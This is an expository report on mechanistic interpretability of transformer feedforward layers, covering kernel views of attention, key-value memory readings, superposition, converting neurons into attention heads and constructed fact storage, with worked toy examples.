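# Interpreting the feedforward layers of transformers: pairwise structure, attribution, sparse dictionaries, decoders and constructed geometry

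## What a feedforward layer computes and what attention has that it lacks

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly every large language model is a transformer. Its layers alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feedforward layers, also called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, which transform the vector at each token separately. Researchers have had far more success explaining what attention layers compute, even though most of the parameters are in feedforward layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put the feedforward share at two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and called their lack of progress on those layers a major weakness of the work.

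Much of the difference between attention and a feedforward layer is that attention computes a score for every pair of tokens and a feedforward layer doesn't. An analyst can print attention's scores as a table and read them.

### The residual stream and the two kinds of layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model replaces each token with a vector (512 numbers long in the base model) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In the language models that followed, each block has an attention layer and then a feedforward layer. Every layer computes an update and adds it to the vectors it received. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added, leaving aside some normalization steps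 that rescale each token's vector separately.

Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$, as a row. An attention head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = x_iW_Q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_K$ and a value $v_i = x_iW_V$. It then computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

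where $d_k$ is the length of the queries and keys. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the key at position $j$ fits the query at position $i$. The middle step, the softmax, turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask removes every pair in which $j$ comes after $i$. A layer runs several such heads side by side, eight in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, and each head has its own table of weights.

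The feedforward layer has a simpler formula:

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V = \sum_m f(x \cdot K_m)\, V_m .$$

Here $K$ and $V$ are fixed weight matrices with rows $K_m$ and $V_m$, and $f$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. (The letters come from work that treats these layers as key–value memories, and are unrelated to the keys and values of attention, which the head computes for each token.) The original layer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and had bias terms, which are omitted here. Each term of the sum is one neuron's output. Neuron $m$ takes the dot product of the input with its incoming weights $K_m$, applies $f$, multiplies its outgoing vector $V_m$ by the result, and adds the product to the residual stream. The original layer had 2,048 neurons for a stream of width 512, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the same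 four-to-one ratio as typical.

Many newer models use a gated layer instead. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, who had also co-written the original transformer paper, replaced the first half of the layer with a product of two projections of the same input:

$$\text{FF}_{\text{gated}}(x) = \big(f(xG^{\top}) \odot xU^{\top}\big)V ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Neuron $m$ now has two incoming weight vectors, and its activation is $f(x\cdot G_m)\,(x \cdot U_m)$. The choice of $f$ gives each variant its name: a sigmoid makes it a GLU, ReLU a ReGLU, GELU a GEGLU and Swish a SwiGLU. Without any $f$ the layer is bilinear. SwiGLU has spread widely, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it.

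### Attention as a kernel smoother

Statisticians had a formula shaped like attention half a century earlier. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson each proposed to estimate an unknown value at a point $x$ by averaging the known values $y_j$ at other points, with more weight on points similar to $x$:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_j \frac{\kappa(x, x_j)}{\sum_l \kappa(x, x_l)}\, y_j .$$

The function $\kappa$, called the kernel, takes two objects and returns a number for how strongly they are related. Replacing $\kappa$ with $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$ and the $y_j$ with the value vectors gives exactly the attention formula. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) described attention as a kernel smoother over the tokens, with the mask deciding which tokens enter the average.

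Softmax attention is closest to classical kernel regression when all queries and keys have length one. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert k - q\rVert^2/2h^2)$, where the bandwidth $h$ sets how far the average reaches. For unit vectors $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert k - q\rVert^2 = 1 - k\cdot q$, so the kernel equals $\exp(k\cdot q/h^2)$ times a constant, which cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. This gives softmax attention with $h^2 = \sqrt{d}$, so the bandwidth is $d^{1/4}$ and grows with the dimension. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) has the same identity but calls $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ the bandwidth, and concludes that a larger $d_k$ makes a head more selective. For queries and keys of fixed length, a larger $d_k$ makes the head less selective, because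 dividing the scores by a larger number flattens the weights.

*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that attention learns its similarity measure from the responses it has to predict, while a classical smoother takes similarity from the positions of the data points. Attention therefore need not measure distance in a space given in advance.

Attention is not a kernel in the stricter sense of the word. Wright and Gonzalez (2021), in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, state the two conditions a function must meet. It must be symmetric, $\kappa(x,y) = \kappa(y,x)$, and positive semidefinite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, \kappa(x_i,x_j) \ge 0$ for any points $x_i$ and any real numbers $c_i$. A function that meets both conditions is an inner product in some feature space, with the same map applied to both arguments.

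Attention scores need not be symmetric or positive semidefinite, and two tokens are enough to show both. Let $A = (1,0)$ and $B = (0,1)$, and take a head with $d_k = 1$ whose query is a token's first coordinate and whose key is its second. The score from $A$ to $B$ is $1 \times 1 = 1$, but the score from $B$ to $A$ is $0 \times 0 = 0$, so the scores are not symmetric. Give $A$ the weight $c = 1$ and $B$ the weight $c = -1$, multiply each score by the weights of its two tokens, and add the results over all ordered pairs. The sum is $0 - 1 - 0 + 0 = -1$, so the scores are not positive semidefinite. The sum is still negative if we exponentiate the scores, as the softmax does, because it becomes $1 - e - 1 + 1 \approx -1.72$.

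The source of the trouble is that queries and keys have separate matrices. Candanedo (2026), in *Attention Geometry*, a single-author preprint whose larger aim is to treat attention as diffusion on a learned geometry, shows that discarding the asymmetric part of the score does not cure it. With $M = W_QW_K^{\top}$,

$$M + M^{\top} = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_Q + W_K)(W_Q + W_K)^{\top} - \tfrac{1}{2}(W_Q - W_K)(W_Q - W_K)^{\top},$$

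which is one positive semidefinite matrix minus another. The subtracted matrix vanishes when queries and keys share the same projection, but a standard head has no reason to satisfy that.

So attention has a kernel in the loose, regression sense, and Santos and colleagues warn readers not to confuse it with the strict one. A high score means that one token's key fits the other's query, not that the two tokens are alike, so Wright and Gonzalez need two feature maps to describe the score, one for each role. The asymmetry may not matter much for performance. Tsai and colleagues got similar results from symmetric kernels in experiments on translation and sequence prediction, though those were small 2019 models.

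### Why a feedforward layer has no token-to-token table

The case against looking for such a table in a feedforward layer is short enough to set out in steps.

1. An affinity between two tokens is a number that depends on the contents of two positions. If the vector at position $j$ changes and everything else stays put, the affinity between $i$ and $j$ must be able to change.
2. A feedforward layer computes everything at position $i$ from $x_i$ alone. For a whole sequence $X$, $\text{FF}(X)_i = \text{FF}(x_i)$.
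3. Therefore $\partial\, \text{FF}(X)_i / \partial x_j = 0$ whenever $j \neq i$, whatever the weights are. The same holds for every neuron's activation at position $i$.
4. So no number that the layer computes is an affinity between two tokens.

Step 2 is a fact about the architecture. Vaswani and colleagues specify that the layer acts on each position "separately and identically", and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* expresses this as the equation above. The same holds for gated layers, because both projections start from the same $x_i$. Step 3 mentions neurons because a zero derivative of the output alone would be compatible with a layer that computed a table of token pairs and then discarded it. The neurons' derivatives are also zero, which rules this out.

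Step 1 is a definition, and a reader could dispute it. A feedforward layer can also be correctly described as attention in which every token attends to itself with weight one and to every other token with weight zero. But the table of attention weights is then the identity matrix for every text, so an analyst can't learn anything about a particular text from it.

A two-layer network can relate two tokens if it receives vectors from both, and the argument does not rule this out. Additive attention, the main alternative to dot-product attention before the latter took over, computes its score by passing a query and a key together through a feedforward network with one hidden layer. A transformer's feedforward layer receives only one token's vector at a time.

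The three tokens also illustrate this. The head is the same as before, with each token's value equal to its own vector and no mask. A ReLU feedforward layer acts on the same inputs and has two neurons, one with $K_1 = (2,-1)$ and $V_1 = (1,0)$, and the other with $K_2 = (1,1)$ and $V_2 = (0,1)$. Now suppose $B$ changes from $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$ while $A$ and $C$ stay the same.

| Token | Attention output, before | Attention output, after | Feedforward output, before | Feedforward output, after |
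|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.58, 0.84) | (0.33, 1.58) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| B | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.67, 1.00) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| C | (0.58, 0.84) | (0.33, 1.58) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The attention output changes at all three positions, but the feedforward output changes only at $B$. The feedforward layer's full matrix of derivatives has 36 entries (six outputs by six inputs), and the 24 that link different tokens are zero for any choice of weights.

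### What the argument leaves open

The argument applies only to pairs of tokens, and a feedforward layer involves other kinds of pairs. For each neuron, the layer computes a number $x \cdot K_m$ that relates a token's vector to a learned weight vector. Santos and colleagues describe a transformer variant, Memory Mosaics, that replaces the feedforward layer with attention over a fixed set of learned memory slots, which makes this relation explicit. A gated layer multiplies two projections of the same input, and so relates features within one token's vector. Training also creates a relation between the current input and the examples that shaped the weights.

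Other tokens can also affect a feedforward layer's output at position $i$, because attention has already mixed them into the vector the layer receives there. If the example's two layers are put in sequence, the feedforward layer receives $C$ plus the attention output at $C$. Its output there is now $(1.31, 3.42)$ before the change to $B$ and $(0.09, 3.91)$ after it, so changing $B$ nearly switches off a neuron at $C$. The derivative in step 3 is still zero because it holds the layer's other inputs fixed, but $B$ does influence the result, and attribution through the nonlinearity aims to trace that influence. The feedforward layer also affects later attention, because whatever it adds at a position goes into the queries and keys of the next attention layer. Candanedo uses this by grouping each feedforward layer with the attention layer after it, though the pairwise scores in that grouping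 still come from attention.

An analyst can also build a token-to-token kernel from the layer's outputs. The simplest is the dot product of two outputs, $\text{FF}(x_i)\cdot\text{FF}(x_j)$. For the original three tokens, it gives 4 for $A$ and $C$, 2 for $B$ and $C$, and 1 for $A$ and $B$. This kernel is symmetric and positive semidefinite, so it meets the strict definition of a kernel, which attention's own score does not. But the layer never computes these values, so discarding them leaves the model's output unchanged, whereas removing the attention weights would change it.

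That is the difference between native and constructed structure. The layer computes native quantities in its forward pass, while the analyst computes constructed ones from the layer's weights, activations or training history. Constructed structure can still be good evidence about a layer, just as a correlation can be good evidence about a machine that computes no correlations. But it needs more justification, because the analyst could have chosen another construction. Here, the dot product of the neuron activations would have been as natural a choice as the dot product of the outputs. The two happen to give the same table in this toy example, but in general they give different ones.

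Affinity, which belongs to a pair, also differs from attribution, which divides an output among the things that produced it. In the original example, token $C$ gives an attention weight of 0.42 to both $B$ and itself, but $B$'s value is $(0,1)$, so $B$ contributes nothing to the first coordinate of the output at $C$. Attribution is also possible without affinity. An analyst can divide a feedforward layer's output among its neurons, or trace it back to earlier tokens, even though the layer doesn't relate any two tokens to each other.

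### Neurons, polysemanticity and superposition

A feedforward layer does compute a kind of native table, with a row for each token, a column for each neuron, and an activation in each entry. This table is harder to interpret than an attention table, where both axes are tokens that anyone can read, because someone first has to find out what each neuron stands for.

Elhage and colleagues list several decent reasons to expect that to be feasible. Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior, so single coordinates of the stream have no special status. But the function $f$ acts on each neuron separately, which ought to encourage features (the properties of the input that the model represents) to line up with individual neurons. There are also four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. In practice, the group found it much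 harder to form hypotheses about neurons than about attention heads. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

The usual obstacle is polysemanticity, which means that a single neuron responds to several unrelated properties, so no one label fits it. In a February 2023 comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, co-author Chris Olah reported that Black and colleagues had since found significant evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic. He also mentioned an exception, a neuron identified by Miller and Neo that has to do with the word "an".

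The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose three features have unit directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so the dot product of any two is $-0.5$. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, then reading along the three directions gives 1, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, and a ReLU turns the two false readings into zero. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. The overlap therefore causes little error when features are rare, but more when they often occur together. It also makes single coordinates hard to interpret. If one feature lies along the first axis, all three features change the first coordinate and two of them change the second.

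Superposition therefore predicts polysemantic neurons. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition, and Olah mentions competing explanations, including the polytope lens of Black and colleagues. The residual stream also creates pressure toward superposition. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons have to communicate through it.

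The nonlinearity also makes a feedforward layer harder to analyze than an attention head. If an analyst records a head's attention weights and holds them fixed, everything else the head does is linear. In an attention-only model, the final scores for the next token then become a linear function of the input tokens, so the analyst can multiply the matrices out and inspect each path from input to output. A feedforward layer's activation function prevents this expansion. As a result, most interpretations now come from a sparse replacement network that researchers train to imitate the layer or reconstruct its activations, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. The features of such a network are constructed structure in the sense defined above, and they are informative about the model only to the extent that the imitation is faithful.

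### A readable attention map is not yet an explanation

Ladner and Althoff also write that an attention layer can usually be interpreted directly, because it computes an interpretable relation between tokens. This is a fair contrast with neurons, but the table of attention weights does not by itself explain the output. One reason is that tokens with equal weights can make unequal contributions, as they did in the toy example. In real heads, Elhage and colleagues observe that a head with nothing to match will sometimes put its weight on a default token whose value vector is small, so a large weight moves very little information. They therefore prefer to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector before reading the table.

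A deeper difficulty is that heads build on one another. The best-known case is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small two-layer attention-only models. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the present token, and raises the probability of that token coming next again. Its attention map is easy to read and often predicts the model's behaviour, but doesn't show how the head finds the right position. That depends on a head in the layer below, which copies some information about the previous token into each position. The earlier head's map shows only that it attends one step back, so an analyst who read the two maps separately would miss its purpose. Gradient-based attribution can also miss the earlier head's role. When the induction head's attention is concentrated on one position, its softmax saturates and the gradient on the key becomes small,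 so the attribution gives little credit to the token that made the match possible.

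## Feedforward layers as key–value memories

A feedforward layer computes a score $x \cdot K_m$ between a token and each neuron, not between two tokens. In the key–value reading, $K_m$ is a key that describes some pattern, the score measures how well the input matches it, and the outgoing vector $V_m$ is a value that the layer adds in proportion to the match. The formula $\sum_m f(x\cdot K_m)\,V_m$ has this form, so the reading is correct as arithmetic, but it remains an open question whether the keys stand for anything a person could recognize.

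### The same form as attention, with fixed keys

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) developed this interpretation into a research programme. The paper starts from neural memories, an older design that stores pairs of key and value vectors and reads them out as $\text{softmax}(xK^{\top})V$. A feedforward layer is identical except that it replaces the softmax with the activation function $f$. Attention has the same form, so the two can be compared term by term.

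| | Attention head | Feedforward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Query | a projection of the token's vector | the token's vector itself |
| Keys and values | computed from the tokens of the present text | fixed weights, the same for every text |
| Number of keys | one for each visible token | one for each neuron |
| From score to coefficient | softmax over all the scores together | $f$ applied to each score alone |

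The fixed keys matter most for interpretation. An analyst can look up the token corresponding to an attention key, but a feedforward key is a vector learned in training and has no corresponding token.

Because there is no softmax, each key's coefficient depends only on its own score. Suppose three keys have scores of 2, 1 and $-1$, and the first score then drops to 0. Under a softmax, the second key's weight rises from 0.26 to 0.67, although its own score hasn't changed. Under ReLU, its coefficient stays at 1. Any number of keys can match at once, and if none match, a ReLU layer without biases adds nothing. An attention head's weights must sum to 1, which is why some heads put their weight on a default token when nothing matches.

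Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, make the reverse comparison, describing an attention head as a two-layer network. For a fixed text of $t$ tokens, the network's weights come from the text and its hidden layer has $t$ units, one for each score. Hidden unit $j$ belongs to token $j$ by construction. This makes attention readable, but Lu and Yang regard it as a limitation, because the head can't learn its own set of hidden units as an ordinary feedforward layer can. Their redesigned head mixes the positions, and they report better performance than softmax attention for the same number of parameters.

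In a gated layer, the coefficient of neuron $m$ is $f(x\cdot G_m)(x\cdot U_m)$, a product of two scores. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, treat $U_m$ as the key and the other factor as a learned reweighting of the match. This is a reasonable convention, but the coefficient depends on how well $x$ matches both $G_m$ and $U_m$. It can also be large and negative. In a SwiGLU layer with $x\cdot G_m = 2$ and $x\cdot U_m = -3$, it is about $-5.3$, so the layer subtracts a multiple of the value.

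### What the keys and values of one model responded to

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters, which Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, so the model has 65,536 keys. They sampled ten keys at random from each layer. For each key, they computed the neuron's activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. For each key, one graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes and labelled each pattern shallow, such as a recurring word, or semantic, such as a recurring topic.

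The annotators found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where one first-layer key responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one key responded to passages that were about television shows but shared no wording. In a second test, which did not depend on annotators, the group deleted the first, the last or a random token from the top 50 prefixes of each of 1,600 keys. Deleting the last token changed the activation most, as expected if keys respond to particular endings, and the effect was weaker in the upper layers.

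To test the values, the group multiplied each one by the model's output embedding to get a ranking of the vocabulary, which assumes that every layer writes in the same space as the final layer. They then measured how often a value's top token matched the token that followed the prefix that most activated its key. The rate was close to zero up to layer 10 and rose to 3.5% in later layers. Chance would give 0.0004%, so keys and values are related, but the tokens still differed for at least 96% of the neurons in every layer. Even among the 100 values with the most confident top token, only 46 had a top token that followed at least one of their key's top 50 prefixes.

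Single neurons rarely determined a layer's output. On 4,000 held-out prefixes, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active, which is hundreds at a time. In every layer, the top token of the summed output differed from the top token of every individual neuron in at least 68% of cases. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. The layer's output was then added to the residual stream. When this changed the stream's top token, the new token was rarely the layer's own top token and was usually one that neither the layer nor the stream had ranked first. Geva and colleagues conjecture that a layer may often work as a veto, lowering the score of the current top token so that another token replaces it.

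The activation figures also imply that the annotators saw little of each neuron's behaviour. If 10% of neurons are active on a typical input, then a typical neuron is active on about 10% of inputs, or some ten million prefixes of WikiText-103. The annotators read 25 of them, all among the neuron's very strongest activations. Those 25 would tend to resemble one another for any direction in the stream, because vectors that align strongly with the same direction are similar to each other. The paper reports no comparison with random directions. The study therefore supports the claim that a key's strongest matches have something in common, but it is much weaker evidence about what the key contributes on an ordinary input, when hundreds of moderate matches add up.

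### Turning neurons into attention heads

Since a feedforward layer looks so much like attention, an analyst might be able to convert it into attention and read it with the tools that work there. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves that a feedforward layer with $n$ neurons equals a sum of $n$ attention heads, each with queries, keys and values that are single numbers.

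The proof relies on the SiLU activation, $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A softmax over two scores, 0 and $-z$, gives the weights $\sigma(z)$ and $1-\sigma(z)$. An attention head that distributes its weight over two items can therefore compute the factor $\sigma(z)$. The construction has four steps.

1. Add one extra token to the text, the bias token, and one extra coordinate to every vector. The bias token has 1 in that coordinate and 0 everywhere else, and the real tokens have 0 there.
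2. For neuron $m$, choose the query and key weights so that token $i$ has a score of $-x_i\cdot K_m$ with the bias token and 0 with every real token, including itself.
3. Apply a mask that lets each real token see only itself and the bias token.
4. Choose the value weights so that token $i$ carries $(x_i\cdot K_m)V_m$ and the bias token carries zero.

With $z_i = x_i\cdot K_m$, the head's output at token $i$ is $\sigma(z_i)\,z_iV_m + (1-\sigma(z_i))\cdot 0 = \text{SiLU}(z_i)\,V_m$, which is the output of neuron $m$. Summing over all heads gives the layer's output.

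Take the earlier neuron with $K_1 = (2,-1)$, now with SiLU in place of ReLU, and the original tokens $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0,1)$ and $C=(1,1)$. The values of $z$ are 2, $-1$ and 1, and the head's attention table is

| From | to A | to B | to C | to bias token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| B | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.73 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Bias token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every entry between two different real tokens is zero, whatever the text. By step 2, the score from $A$ to $B$ is 0 regardless of what $A$ and $B$ contain, so the mask isn't hiding an affinity. Without the mask, each token would spread equal weight over all the real tokens. Huben and Morris also show how to build the mask into the head's weights by giving every token a code for its position. The zeros then come from the position code and still don't depend on what the tokens contain.

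So the conversion rewrites the layer without revealing any affinity between tokens. Each row of the table contains a single free number, $\sigma(z_i)$, which determines $z_i$. The tables for all $n$ heads therefore contain the same information as the $n$ columns of the layer's activations. The techniques for attention heads do carry over, as Huben and Morris hoped, but they don't reveal much. The usual first step is to hold the attention weights fixed so that the rest of the head is linear, which here means holding $\sigma(z_i)$ fixed. The remaining linear part reads along $K_m$ and writes along $V_m$, both already visible in the weights.

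The conversion would also add a daunting 49,152 attention heads to a layer of GPT-3, which already has 96. GPT-3's feedforward layers have twice as many parameters as its attention layers, but about 500 times as many heads when converted. Huben and Morris suggest that the number of heads may be a better measure of the work needed to interpret them. The theorem is exact for rescaled versions of SiLU and approximate for GELU and ReLU. It doesn't cover SwiGLU, because a SwiGLU neuron multiplies two projections of the token, while an attention value is linear in the token.

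### Storing facts by construction

In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) construct the weights of a feedforward layer directly, without training, so that it stores a given list of facts. Each fact is a pair of vectors, one for a subject ("Rome") and one for its answer ("Italy"). The paper also calls these vectors keys and values, but they are not any neuron's weights, so this report calls them $s_i$ and $a_i$.

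The starting point is a Hebbian memory, the matrix $\sum_i a_i s_i^{\top}$, named after the old idea that connections strengthen between units that are active together. Given an input $x$, it returns $\sum_i a_i\,(s_i\cdot x)$, which adds up the answers in proportion to how much their subjects overlap with $x$. The memory works perfectly if the subjects are at right angles to one another, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ of those. Garcia and colleagues replace the overlap with its square, which shrinks small overlaps much more than large ones (0.1 becomes 0.01). A bilinear layer can do this. Neuron $r$ computes the product $\phi_r(x) = (A_r\cdot x)(G_r\cdot x)$ for two random vectors $A_r$ and $G_r$, and its outgoing vector is $\sum_i a_i\,\phi_r(s_i)$. The output is then

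$$H(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\kappa(s_i, x), \qquad \kappa(s_i,x) = \sum_r \phi_r(s_i)\,\phi_r(x),$$

and with suitable scaling $\kappa(s_i,x)$ approaches $(s_i\cdot x)^2$ as the number of neurons grows.

The layer recalls fact $i$ if its output has a larger dot product with the right answer than with any other. The difference is the decoding margin, and it splits into two parts:

$$\gamma_{ij} = (a_i - a_j)\cdot a_i\;\kappa(s_i,s_i) \;+\; \sum_{t\neq i}(a_i-a_j)\cdot a_t\;\kappa(s_t,s_i).$$

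The first term is the signal from the fact being recalled. The sum is cross-talk from all the other facts, and recall fails when this sum is negative enough to outweigh the signal.

As an example with three facts, let Oslo, Rome and Cairo have the subject vectors $(0.8, 0.6)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$, and let Norway, Italy and Egypt have the answer vectors $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. In two dimensions, three neurons that compute $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$, with outgoing vectors $(-0.64, 0.64)$, $(0.96, 0.96)$ and $(0.64, 0.36)$, can reproduce the squared overlap exactly.

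| Subject | Linear memory: Norway, Italy, Egypt | Margin | Bilinear layer: Norway, Italy, Egypt | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 1.00, 0.88, −0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00, 0.28, −0.28 | 0.72 |
| Rome | 0.60, 0.40, −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.36, 0.64, −0.64 | 0.28 |
| Cairo | −0.28, −0.40, 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.08, −0.64, 0.64 | 0.56 |

The linear memory returns "Norway" for Rome. The signal in favour of Italy over Norway is 1, but Oslo and Cairo each overlap with Rome by 0.6 and subtract that much, leaving a margin of $-0.2$. Squaring the overlaps reduces each to 0.36 and raises the margin to 0.28.

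The margins depend on which answer vector is paired with which subject, as well as on the overlaps. If Norway and Italy exchange vectors and nothing else changes, the cross-talk from Oslo and Cairo cancels when the input is Rome, and the bilinear layer's smallest margin doubles from 0.28 to 0.56. The linear memory now gets all three facts right, and its smallest margin is larger still, at 0.68.

Garcia and colleagues turn these effects into a formula for capacity. When subject and answer vectors spread evenly in all directions, a layer with $m$ neurons that stores $F$ facts has a smallest margin of at least $1 - C\sqrt{F\log F/(md)}$ for some constant $C$. Keeping this bound positive takes on the order of $F\log F$ parameters. No design could have a parameter count that grows more slowly, because $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each have only $2^{bW}$ possible settings, and there are $F^F$ ways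 to assign $F$ answers to $F$ subjects. For other geometries, the bound includes penalties for crowded subjects, for crowded answers and for the first pairing above, in which subjects that overlap have answers that are easy to confuse. The number of parameters needed grows with the square of the combined penalty, so doubling the crowding of the subjects quadruples the size of the layer.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron stores one fact. A layer with one neuron per fact needs a number of parameters proportional to $F\times d$, which is far more than the optimum when $d$ is much larger than $\log F$. An efficient layer has fewer neurons than facts, so some neurons must help store more than one fact.

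It is less clear whether trained models store facts this way. Layers trained by gradient descent on the same facts needed 6 to 10 times fewer parameters than the group's best construction, so training finds a more compact way to store them. The group also took pairs of input and output vectors from a middle feedforward layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and built new layers to store them. The size of these layers grew with the number of facts as predicted, which shows that the theory holds for realistic geometry, but the experiment didn't examine how Qwen's own layer works. Another experiment put a trained fact-storing layer after an attention layer. The fact-storing layer stored all its facts as soon as its smallest margin was above zero, but the combined block answered reliably only at larger margins, because the attention layer outputs a slightly wrong version of the subject.

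The title of the paper rests on a more general theorem, that any feedforward layer is already a Hebbian memory. Choose inputs $x_1,\dots,x_F$, record the layer's outputs $y_i$, and let $\hat\Sigma$ be the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of neuron activations. If $\hat\Sigma$ is invertible, then for every input $z$

$$\text{FF}(z) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i y_i\;\phi(x_i)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z).$$

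The proof takes one line, because $\frac1F\sum_i y_i\phi(x_i)^{\top}$ equals the output weights times $\hat\Sigma$, and the inverse cancels $\hat\Sigma$. It holds even if the layer has never processed the inputs $x_i$ before. Random vectors work equally well, as long as there are enough of them to make $\hat\Sigma$ invertible. The theorem is therefore an exact and convenient way to rewrite a layer, but it can't be used to identify which examples the layer has stored. Measuring a layer's affinity with its actual training examples requires other tools.

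### Facts in the embeddings and a layer that selects

All of this assumes that the subject vectors come from elsewhere and contain no information about the answers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and finds a different role for the feedforward layer. In its task, a one-layer transformer must produce the right attribute for every pairing of $N$ subjects with $R$ relations, such as birthplace and occupation. If the model can learn its embeddings, it can store all $R$ attributes of a subject in that subject's vector, with one block for each relation. The feedforward layer then only has to select the block for the relation in the question.

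ReLU neurons can do this simply. Let $b$ be one binary digit of the birthplace code, and let $r$ be 1 if the question is about birthplace and 0 otherwise. Then $\text{ReLU}(b + r - 1)$ equals $b$ when the question is about birthplace and 0 when it isn't. A set of such neurons copies out the right block without storing any facts. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that vectors of dimension on the order of $R\log N$ are enough, with a feedforward layer of about the same width. The facts are now stored in the embedding table, as $N$ subject vectors, instead of in the layer. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar.

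Training led to the same kind of solution. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, models that could learn their embeddings memorized all the facts at a width of 128, while models with frozen random embeddings needed 512. In the most persuasive test, the group froze a trained model, drew a new set of facts, and computed subject vectors that encoded them in the old format. The frozen layer answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, which a layer that had stored the old facts could not have done.

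The errors of models that were too narrow also fit this account. Between 78% and 84% of them were attributes of the right subject under the wrong relation, as a failing selector would produce, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. At equal accuracy, such errors made up 84% of the total for learned embeddings and 39% for frozen ones, so the two mechanisms produce different patterns of error.

For real language models, the evidence is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on the vector at the last token of a subject's name and tested them on facts the model could recall from T-REx, a benchmark built from Wikipedia. Across three models, the probes ranked the correct answer first in 53% to 55% of cases, against 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. They did best about three quarters of the way through the models and worse on the initial embeddings.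 Something in the earlier layers therefore adds attributes to the subject's vector, and feedforward layers working as memories are an obvious candidate. Both accounts could be right, with some layers retrieving facts and later ones selecting among them.

### When a key has no single meaning

A match score explains very little unless we can say what the key matches, which can be difficult. In Geva and colleagues' data, one key in layer 5 responded mainly to text ending in "press", whether that meant pushing a button or a group of journalists, and also to text about news. Three of its top 25 prefixes fitted neither pattern, and two of those ended in "switched".

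Jaiswal and colleagues argue that the query, the vector matched against each key, is no easier to interpret than the key, because it mixes the token, its context and everything earlier layers have written. They propose a new architecture, MemoryLLM, in which every feedforward layer receives only the token's original embedding. The possible inputs are then the vocabulary's roughly 128,000 entries, so an analyst can compute every match in advance. When the group clustered tokens by their scores on all the first layer's keys, they found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places. But a token in this model gets the same feedforward output in every sentence, and the group had to restore some context, in a variant called Flex-MemoryLLM, to come close to an ordinary transformer's performance. The design also leaves the keys unchanged. Because the clusters come from whole patterns of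 scores, they don't show that any single key has a meaning.

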